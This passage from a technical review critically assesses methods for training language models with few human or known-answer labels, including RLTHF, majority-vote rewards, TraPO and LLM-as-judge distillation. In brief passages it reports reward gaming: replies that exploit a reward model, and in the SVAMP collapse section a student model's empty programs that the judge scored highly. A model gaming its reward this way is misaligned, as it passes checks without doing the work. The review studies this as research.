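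### Can one cut-off separate good answers from bad?

Lee, Lim and colleagues support the method with a theorem about when a cut-off can separate all the preferred answers from all the rejected ones. It assumes that the scores have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with means $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ and spreads $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_l$. A perfect cut-off then exists with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if $\mu_w-\mu_l=t_1+t_2$ and

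$$n_L\Big(e^{-t_1^2/2\sigma_l^2}+e^{-t_2^2/2\sigma_w^2}\Big)\le\alpha$$

For 611 pairs, $\alpha=0.05$ and both spreads equal to 1, splitting the distance equally gives $t_1=t_2\approx4.5$, so the means must be about nine units apart. The theorem uses a conservative bound, but an exact calculation for independent normal distributions still gives nearly eight units.

A realistic reward model falls far short of this separation. If it ranks 75% of pairs correctly and its scores are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the mean scores of preferred and rejected answers are only 0.95 apart. The best cut-off then sorts 68% of single answers correctly. Pseudo-labels can still be useful at that level, but the theorem doesn't show that they will be. The paper describes the theorem as a conceptual foundation. The practical method doesn't need it, because it picks the cut-off with the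 fewest errors, which doesn't have to be perfect.

A shared cut-off also needs scores to be comparable across questions, which the theorem doesn't address. Human comparisons give no reason to expect this, because each one shows only which of two answers to the same question is better. SSPO's scores also depend on how predictable the wording is. A wrong answer such as "We open at nine" might average −0.2 per token, and a correct, careful explanation of a kettle repair −1.5, before multiplying by $\beta$. A cut-off at −1 would then mark the wrong answer as good and the correct one as bad.

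The team's toy experiment suggests SSPO can also learn from something other than the labels. Each prompt lists ten random words, with the shortest as the preferred answer and the longest as the rejected one. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, learnt from up to 100 labelled pairs, and SSPO also used 1,000 single answers. In some runs, the team swapped the preferred and rejected words in half the pairs.

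| Labelled pairs | SSPO, correct labels | SSPO, half swapped | DPO, half swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.1% | 75.7% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 87.9% | 65.6% | 56.7% |
| 100 | 96.0% | 56.3% | 55.4% |

Lee, Lim and colleagues take the third column as evidence that SSPO withstands noisy labels. But if half the labels are wrong, they carry no information on average about which word is better, so the 75.7% must come from something else. The figure falls as the team adds pairs, as one would expect if those pairs were outweighing that other source.

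That source could be GPT-2 itself. Short words are often common, so the model may already have given them higher scores. SSPO would then classify them as good and strengthen a preference that happened to match the rule. DPO also scored above 50% without seeing the single answers, which is consistent with a bias in the starting model. The choice of training settings could also play a part, as could luck, since the swaps may not cancel out exactly in a set of ten pairs. A simple check would be to make the longest word the right answer. If SSPO then fell below 50% with half the labels swapped, its success on the original task would be confirmation bias that happened to favour the right answers.

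### AI labels without any human comparisons

An off-the-shelf language model can judge pairs without learning from any of the company's comparisons. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), which Google first released in 2023, compared this approach with ordinary RLHF. A large version of PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, judged pairs of answers, and a reward model learnt from its judgements. The large model saw every pair in both orders, because its choice depended partly on which answer came first. A much smaller PaLM 2 model was then trained by reinforcement learning, with the reward model scoring its answers.

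Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained with AI labels to those of the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained with human labels. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. In direct comparisons, raters liked the two kinds of models about equally. When the goal was to avoid harmful answers, 88% of answers were harmless with AI labels, compared with 76% with human labels and 64% for SFT.

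When the judge was as small as the model being trained, raters still preferred the trained model's summaries to the SFT model's 68% of the time. They preferred them 74% of the time when the small judge scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. Direct scoring avoids relying on a reward model that goes out of date as the answers change, but it doesn't correct the judge's mistakes.

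Combining human and AI labels brought no improvement over human labels alone, although the team thinks other ways of combining them might. For summaries and everyday conversation, the AI labels may have contained much of the same information as the human ones. The company's questions are different, because a general model lacks the company's refund rules unless someone puts them in the prompt.

The company can measure this problem cheaply by having an AI judge the 1,000 pairs its staff have already compared. If the AI agrees with the staff on 75% of the pairs, that figure has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

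### Sending people to the doubtful labels

If an AI labels the pairs and gets a quarter of them wrong, a company would ideally have its staff correct only that quarter. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) looks for the mistakes by training a reward model on the AI's labels and checking which labels disagree with the reward model's predictions.

This can work because a reward model tends to learn the patterns that recur in its training data. Suppose the AI preferred the answer with a delivery date for nine similar questions and the answer without one for the tenth. The reward model will probably score the dated answer higher in all ten cases, and so contradict the tenth label. For each pair, the method computes

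$$\Delta=r_\phi(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r_\phi(x,y_{\text{other}})$$

where the AI preferred $y_{\text{chosen}}$, and sorts the pairs by $\Delta$. Pairs with a large positive $\Delta$ are mostly correct. Labels with a strongly negative $\Delta$ are so likely to be wrong that the method reverses them without asking anyone. People label pairs with less extreme values, where the reward model sees little difference or mildly disagrees.

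The next reward model trains on the human labels and the AI labels that seem reliable. The method repeats each human label in the training set, usually four times, so that the AI labels don't outweigh the human ones. After several rounds on a quarter of the data, the latest reward model labels the whole dataset for DPO.

The team tested this on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data and on Reddit summaries. GPT-4o supplied the AI labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the final models' answers with those of an SFT model.

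| Labels used for DPO | Helpful and Harmless | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF used human labels on 6% of the Helpful and Harmless data and 7% of the Reddit data. Both datasets are large, so these shares come to roughly 9,700 and 6,500 comparisons.

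### How 6% of the labels could beat all of them

Before testing RLTHF, the team trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed those that disagreed with its predictions, which changed 25% of the Helpful and Harmless labels and 20% of the Reddit ones. Whenever RLTHF required a human label, the team looked it up in the edited dataset instead of asking a person. Each "human" label therefore depended on a model trained on every original label. A company that pays for 6% of the labels can't make this correction, because it doesn't have the rest to train on.

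Xu and colleagues reversed the labels because both datasets contain many errors, and DPO worked better afterwards. With the original human labels, the win rates were 51.0% and 59.4%. But the corrected labels follow a pattern that one reward model has already learnt, so they should be easier for another reward model to predict. This helps explain how RLTHF got close to full annotation, but not how it did better, because the full-annotation baseline used the same corrected labels.

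The team attributes the result to RLTHF leaving out doubtful pairs when it trains the reward model that labels the dataset. This is plausible. A reward model trained on RLTHF's final labels agreed with the corrected labels on 91.8% of Helpful and Harmless test pairs, and some of the disagreements may have been improvements. Claude may also have favoured the mixture of GPT-4o's and human preferences. Preferences shared by Claude and GPT-4o can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o's labels alone gave no improvement over SFT on this dataset.

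Chance may account for part of RLTHF's lead over full annotation. With 4,000 test prompts per dataset, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The leads of 2.4 and 2.1 points are each about twice the standard error of the difference, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The experiment is better evidence that RLTHF can match full annotation under favourable conditions than that RLTHF beats it.

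GPT-4o's labels for the Helpful and Harmless data were 74.7% accurate, and RLTHF raised this to 89.6%. Having people correct a random 6% of the labels would add only about 1.5 points, and even if every label they checked was wrong, it would add only 6. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the reward model applying the corrections to other pairs.

How the method trains on the corrections therefore matters. The team tested this with GPT-4o mini as the AI labeller and measured the reward model's accuracy after five rounds.

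| Version | Helpful and Harmless | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, without repeating them or filtering the AI labels | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full RLTHF | 87.7% | 83.7% |

In RLTHF, targeted human labels barely helped until Xu and colleagues repeated them and filtered out doubtful AI labels. The random baseline, as they describe it, mixes human labels into the AI ones without either step, so RLTHF's lead may come mostly from these steps. A fairer baseline would repeat the random human labels and filter the AI labels in the same way. That comparison is missing, and it matters because choosing examples at random is much simpler than targeting them.

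The second row also seems to conflict with SSRM, where repeated self-training helped a lot, but the two models had different data to learn from. SSRM's model could return to human comparisons in every round and had a large pool of pairs it had not yet learnt from. RLTHF's model had already learnt from an AI label on every pair, so further rounds could only reuse the information in those labels.

The method also misses mistakes that the AI makes consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, the reward model will too, and those pairs will appear among the safest. Before the first correction, people check a sample of the safe-looking pairs, but it makes up less than 0.1% of the data, which would be fewer than ten of the company's 10,000 pairs.

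### Targeted or random labelling?

Active preference learning also chooses which pairs people should label, usually without a prior set of AI labels. Labelling a pair that the model rates 50–50 provides a full bit of information, compared with about 0.47 bits if the model is already 90% sure. The label helps if the model is unsure because it has never seen a warranty question, but it is largely arbitrary if the two answers are equally good. Christiano and colleagues found that asking about the clips on which their reward models disagreed most was sometimes worse than choosing at random.

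*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using online DPO, where the model writes new answers throughout training. The selection rule first picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward. The paper compared this rule with picking pairs at random, using the same number of labels. Other models provided the labels, from a small reward model to the GPT-5 family.

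Active selection did not consistently improve win rate over random selection, and each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues think a pretrained model's newly generated answers are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

Active selection's clearest benefit was preventing collapse. When the team trained Gemma 2B to avoid harmful answers, with a safety reward model as the judge, random selection lowered its average accuracy on seven general tests by 9.6 points. The standard deviation was 15.9 points, because some runs collapsed and others didn't. With active selection, average accuracy hardly changed. The other models showed much smaller differences. The win rate didn't reveal these collapses, since it could exceed 90% with the weakest judge while general accuracy fell by more than 10 points.

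The experiment tested only one selection rule, which surprisingly favours pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, where the model is already confident about which answer is better. The baselines in *CoAct* (2026) include a rule that picks the pairs the model is least certain about, and the failure of the first rule is only weak evidence against this one. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that many earlier methods took their goals from the general theory of experimental design, which doesn't suit comparisons. They report that their two new selection methods need fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic data.

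Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a much larger reduction in labels in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They matched ordinary RLHF on 200,000 labels with fewer than 20,000. Their system estimates how uncertain its reward model is and uses this to decide which answers to compare. It also updates both the reward model and the language model as labels arrive, and adds a small positive nudge to each reward. The tenfold reduction is the combined effect of these changes. Some of it probably comes from fresh comparisons, which also reduced overoptimisation for Wolf and colleagues without any targeting. The team's thousandfold figure for a million labels is an extrapolation.

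With a budget of 1,000 comparisons, the company has little reason to start with an elaborate rule for choosing pairs. If staff label only the pairs where the model's predictions are least certain, the company also can't tell how accurate the model is on ordinary customer questions, because its accuracy on the labelled pairs will be much lower, by an unknown amount. To find out whether any of these methods has helped, the company needs to test the model on a few hundred randomly chosen comparisons kept out of training.

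## Reinforcement learning when only some questions have known answers

Some of the company's questions, such as those about refunds, have a single right answer that a program can check. Each attempt at these questions earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Missing labels are easier to study with known answers than with human preferences, because known answers give an exact standard, as the scores did in the Atari experiments. An experimenter can hide three quarters of the answers, train with the rest and measure how much accuracy is lost. The experimenter can also check the pseudo-labels against the hidden answers to see which were wrong.

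The results don't carry over directly to matters of taste or judgement. Most methods for the unlabelled questions rely on the model reaching the same answer several times. Two attempts at a calculation can produce the same number, but two good replies to an angry customer will almost never match. A known answer is also harder to exploit than a reward model, because a longer or more confident-sounding reply earns no reward if the number is wrong.

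Some tasks lie in between, such as checking claims, which *DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to do. A model's verdicts on a claim can be counted like answers to a calculation, but three of the method's seven rewards depend on the true verdict, so an unlabelled claim provides less reliable guidance than a labelled one.

### Reward by majority vote

When a question has no known answer, the usual substitute is a vote among several attempts by the model. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and every attempt that reached it gets the reward.

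Suppose a customer returns an item that cost 80 dollars, and the company keeps a 10% restocking fee. The right refund is 72 dollars. The model forgets the fee in 60% of its attempts and answers 80, and it answers 72 in the other 40%. With enough attempts, 80 wins the vote, so training rewards the attempts that forgot the fee. If each update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5, the share of right answers changes as follows:

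| Updates | Rewarding the majority answer | Rewarding the known answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 31% | 50% |
| 2 | 23% | 60% |
| 5 | 8% | 84% |
| 10 | 1% | 97% |

In the middle column, the model becomes more confident in its answer as its performance gets worse. Once all its attempts give the same answer, the update for this question is zero, so further training on it can't recover the right answer.

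More attempts don't help either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The model's most common answer may be wrong, or a small sample may fail to show which answer is most common. For a question with two possible answers, of which the model gives the right one with probability $\rho$, the chance of the second error in a vote among $m$ attempts is at most

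$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

This shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, but the first error remains. In the refund example, a vote among five attempts picks the right amount 32% of the time, by luck, while a vote among 101 attempts does so about 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can generally detect a wrong majority without outside labels, so their method only makes training more cautious when the vote is split.

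Voting can also help a great deal. If the model had given the correct fee in 60% of its attempts, the vote would have pushed it towards the right answer. In *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026), majority-vote training raised accuracy on five benchmarks by an average of 20.4 percentage points over untrained models. A vote that also took account of the reasoning and the model's confidence raised it by 21.7 points.

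These gains depend on the model already giving the correct answer more often than any single wrong one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often as questions get harder. The harder questions are usually the ones a company wants help with.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) points out that GRPO can make this worse. If a fraction $f$ of the attempts gave the winning answer, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards gives each of those attempts a weight of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. The weight is 0.58 when the answer wins with 75% of the votes, and 1.73 when it wins with only 25% because the other votes are scattered. Each attempt that gave the more doubtful answer therefore gets three times the weight.

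### How TraPO chooses unlabelled questions

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TRAPO*, use a small set of known answers to decide which votes to trust. Their method, TraPO, starts from a hybrid reward. For an attempt $y$ at a question $q$,

$$R(y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } q \text{ is labelled and } y \text{ reaches the known answer}\\ 1 & \text{if } q \text{ is unlabelled and } y \text{ reaches the majority answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

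Training then proceeds in four steps:

1. For the first few passes over the data, the model attempts every question eight times but learns only from the labelled ones.
2. After each pass, TraPO records the share of successful attempts at each question. For an unlabelled question, an attempt counts as successful if it agrees with the majority. The sequence of these shares is the question's learning trajectory.
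3. TraPO compares each unlabelled question's trajectory with the average trajectory of the labelled questions.
4. The model trains on the labelled questions and on the unlabelled ones with similar trajectories. Those trajectories join the reference set, and the selection is repeated after every pass.

Step 3 relies on the model having learnt only from verified answers so far. If it becomes more consistent on an unlabelled question at the same pace as it becomes more accurate on the labelled ones, the same skill may explain both.

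To measure similarity, TraPO treats the two trajectories $T_u$ and $\bar T$ as lists of numbers and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\frac{T_u\cdot\bar T}{\lVert T_u\rVert\,\lVert\bar T\rVert}$$

It accepts the 10% of unlabelled questions with the highest similarity, plus any others above a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. Suppose the labelled questions average 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over four passes. Three invented unlabelled questions would then score as follows:

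| Agreement with the majority over four passes | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.375, 0.5, 0.625, 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97 |
| 0.75, 0.5, 0.375, 0.25 | 0.82 |

The ranking makes sense, but the threshold is puzzling. All three questions pass it easily, including the one where agreement is falling. With eight attempts, at least one always agrees with the majority, so the shares never drop below one eighth and low similarities should be rare. Yet Yang and colleagues report that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 increased accuracy by 3.2 points. Either many attempts produced no usable answer, or the program does something that isn't in the formula.

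When the unlabelled questions were ranked by similarity score, the model was over 40 percentage points more accurate on the top tenth than on the bottom tenth. A wrong answer can still score highly, because a mistake that spreads steadily through the model's attempts also produces a rising trajectory.

### What the unlabelled questions added

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition-style mathematics problems. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests and on three tests of general and scientific knowledge.

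| Training | Labelled questions | Unlabelled questions | Mathematics | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best method without labels | 0 | 45,000 | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| Known answers only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Known answers and majority vote | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2% | 50.2% |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| Known answers only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% | 59.7% |
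| Known answers only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% | 57.3% |

TraPO reached 42.6%, compared with 39.4% for reinforcement learning on the 1,000 labelled questions alone and 43.1% with 4,000 known answers. It therefore closed 86% of the gap between the two, $G=(42.6-39.4)/(43.1-39.4)=0.86$. This is a fairer measure than the comparison in the paper's abstract, which is with the 38.3% of the best method without labels. Three runs with the data in different orders averaged 42.8%, with a spread of 0.4 points, so a lucky ordering is unlikely to explain the result.

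The third row shows how much the score depends on which unlabelled questions are used. When trained with majority votes on all 3,000 unlabelled questions, the model did no better than without those questions. It scored 39.7% with a random 30% of them and 41.8% with the 30% that TraPO selected.

When the team combined 1,000 labelled mathematics questions with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other subjects, majority voting lowered the mathematics score from 39.4% to 35.2% and the score on the other tests from 52.1% to 45.8%. TraPO raised the two scores to 41.0% and 56.9%. A company is in the same position if its labelled questions cover one subject and its unlabelled questions cover the rest.

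TraPO's gain also depends on its settings. It scored 39.2% after a warm-up of only two passes, 39.6% with a threshold of 0.7, and 38.5% when it accepted the top half of the unlabelled questions. Each of these changes removed nearly all of its advantage over training on the labelled questions alone. A company would need more questions with known answers to find settings that work.

Yang and colleagues also used a validation set to pick the best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from every run, which can hide a collapse. They write that training Llama 3.1 8B without labels led to a collapse within tens of steps, yet in their table majority voting, which trains without labels, scores 19.5% in mathematics, up from 17.1% before training. The table probably shows a checkpoint from before the collapse, and someone with no known answers would not have known to stop there.

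*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by much of the same group, finds that TraPO uses only about 12.3% of the unlabelled questions whose majority answer is reliable. The trajectory of a single question fluctuates, so TraPO rejects many good questions. GeoMin instead records the model's internal representations of right and wrong attempts at labelled questions, then checks whether the majority attempts at an unlabelled question resemble the right ones. The paper reports a gain of 4.1 points over the strongest earlier method and, with 10% of the labels, a higher score than full labelling. But GeoMin also gives up to three times the usual weight to labelled questions where right and wrong attempts look alike. If the fully labelled baseline lacked this weighting, some of GeoMin's lead over it may come from the weighting rather than from the unlabelled questions.

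### Did 4,000 labels really beat 45,000?

TraPO's lead in mathematics is 0.1 points. According to the abstract, TraPO wins on all benchmarks, but in the detailed results it is behind on two of the six mathematics tests and level on a third. It leads on all three of the other tests, by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

Even matching the baseline with 9% of the labels would be remarkable, so other differences between the two training runs matter. The team drew the smaller training sets at random, so careful selection of the 16,000 questions can't explain the result. However, TraPO filters the unlabelled questions during training, while the baseline used all 45,000 questions unfiltered. Removing very hard or confusing questions might have helped the baseline too.

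Training length is a more likely explanation. By the team's figures, a run on 4,000 labelled questions took about 25 hours on eight GPUs and a run on 45,000 took about 57, so each question in the smaller run got roughly five times as much computing. Yang and colleagues connect their result to earlier findings that many passes over a small set can beat fewer passes over a large one. The baseline's scores also come from another team's paper, so small differences in training could easily account for a difference of 0.1 points.

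The comparison lacks a control run with known answers to all 16,000 questions. On a set of this size, TraPO scored 44.1% with 2,000 known answers, 45.6% with 4,000 and 45.9% with 8,000. If labelling the remaining 8,000 questions raised the score even slightly, full labelling would beat both TraPO with 4,000 labels and the baseline with 45,000. The last result in the table is therefore weak evidence that pseudo-labels can replace known answers. The experiment with 1,000 labels is much better evidence, because its fully labelled run used the same number of questions.

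### A stronger model as judge

A company can also ask a stronger model whether each attempt is right. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this with Galactica-125M, a very small model that solved GSM8K problems by writing short Python programs. It started from a brief round of SFT. During reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B, a model 64 times as large, read each program and answered "Yes" or "No" to the question of whether it was correct. The reward was

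$$\frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes})+p(\text{No})}$$

and the team set rewards below 0.35 to zero. If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, the attempt earns 0.75. In a test on GSM8K, the judge gave a correct program a higher score than an incorrect one in 88% of pairs.

Some runs added a second score from a reranker, a 6.7-billion-parameter model already trained to recognise correct GSM8K solutions. The labelled data were 7,356 GSM8K questions, and the unlabelled data were 385,461 similar questions written by GPT-4.

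| Source of reward | Extra questions | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known answers | none | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| Known answers and judge | none | 30.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge | 385,461 | 33.1% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4's answers, treated as correct | 385,461 | 36.0% | 26.6% |
| Known answers and judge | 385,461 | 35.1% | 22.1% |
| Judge and reranker | 385,461 | 40.7% | 25.3% |
| Known answers, judge and reranker | 385,461 | 40.1% | 25.3% |

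The paper highlights a rise in accuracy from 30.48% with known answers alone to 40.11% with all three rewards, but the second model had 53 times as many questions to learn from. When the team added the judge without adding questions, accuracy rose to only 30.63%, a difference of two test questions. The judge therefore adds almost nothing where the answer is known, and helps by making questions without known answers usable. The paper has no similar control for the reranker.

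A small part of the extra data provided most of the gain. With 19,273 of the new questions, the three rewards together reached 36.5%, and the remaining 366,000 or so added less than four percentage points.

Shen and colleagues conclude that scoring attempts during training is better than generating fixed pseudo-labels beforehand, but their table only partly supports this. Pseudo-labels from GPT-4 beat the judge alone, and they had the best result in the table on GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems. Only the runs with the reranker did better on GSM8K, and the reranker had been trained for that task. Even the runs without known answers depended on some labels, because the student had already been trained with SFT on GSM8K solutions.

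The paper's highest GSM8K score, 44.7%, calls for more caution because the unlabelled questions in that run came from GSM-Plus, which consists of variations on GSM8K's test questions. The team hid the answers, but the model still trained on close copies of the test questions.

### Collapse without known answers

Training without known answers was less reliable on SVAMP, another set of school problems. The team trained two small models with the judge alone and with the reranker alone, and three of the four runs collapsed. In one example, the judge scored an empty program from the student much higher than a reasonable program with a mistake in it. Adding the 3,043 known answers prevented collapse in every combination reported.

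Training did not always collapse. Using the judge and reranker together gave the best GSM8K result in the table. However, Shen and colleagues observe that runs without known answers can break down after their peak while the judge's scores stay high. They tried to prevent the empty programs by asking for full reasoning and giving no reward to programs of fewer than four lines, but this sometimes left every attempt with a reward of zero, which caused a different collapse.

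The benefits were smaller or less certain with more capable students. Adding the judge and the extra questions raised a 6.7-billion-parameter model's score from 69.1% to 70.4%, a gain of about 17 of the 1,319 test questions, which could be chance. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, Qwen3-0.6B scored 10.7% with known answers alone and 16.7% with the judge added. But the score with the judge depended on how the two rewards were weighted. Giving the known answers 10%, 50% and 90% of the weight produced scores of 16.7%, 11.3% and 15.4%, respectively. This uneven pattern suggests that much of the difference between runs is noise.

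### Fine-tuning on selected answers instead

The company could use the same labels without any reinforcement learning. SemiEvol, a method from 2025, first fine-tunes a model on the labelled questions. For each unlabelled question, it finds similar labelled ones and puts them in the prompt as examples. Several versions of the model then propose answers, and the method keeps those in which the model is most confident. Finally, it fine-tunes the model on both the known answers and the ones it kept.

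SemiEvol can miss the same errors as a majority vote, but it settles on its pseudo-answers before the final training starts. In the refund example, it might teach the model to answer 80 dollars. Reinforcement learning takes a new vote after every update and rewards the majority answer. This can strengthen an error as the majority grows, but it can also replace a wrong pseudo-label if the model improves between votes.

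Neither Yang and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues compare their methods with SemiEvol or any other method that uses SFT on selected pseudo-answers, although SemiEvol is older than both papers. Shen and colleagues compare SFT with reinforcement learning on the same fully labelled questions. On GSM8K, Galactica-125M reached 25.3% with SFT and 30.5% with a shorter SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning. They also had GPT-4's worked solutions to their 385,461 extra questions, but they used these only to check the student's answers and report no run that trained the student to imitate them.

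TraPO's experiment would be easy to extend to compare reinforcement learning with SFT directly. After the warm-up, one copy of the model could continue with reinforcement learning on the selected questions, while another was trained with SFT on its own attempts that reached the known or majority answer. Both would have the same 1,000 labels, 3,000 unlabelled questions and pseudo-label errors. Without such a test, TraPO's 3.2-point gain shows that well-chosen unlabelled questions can improve reinforcement learning, but not that reinforcement learning is necessary to benefit from them.
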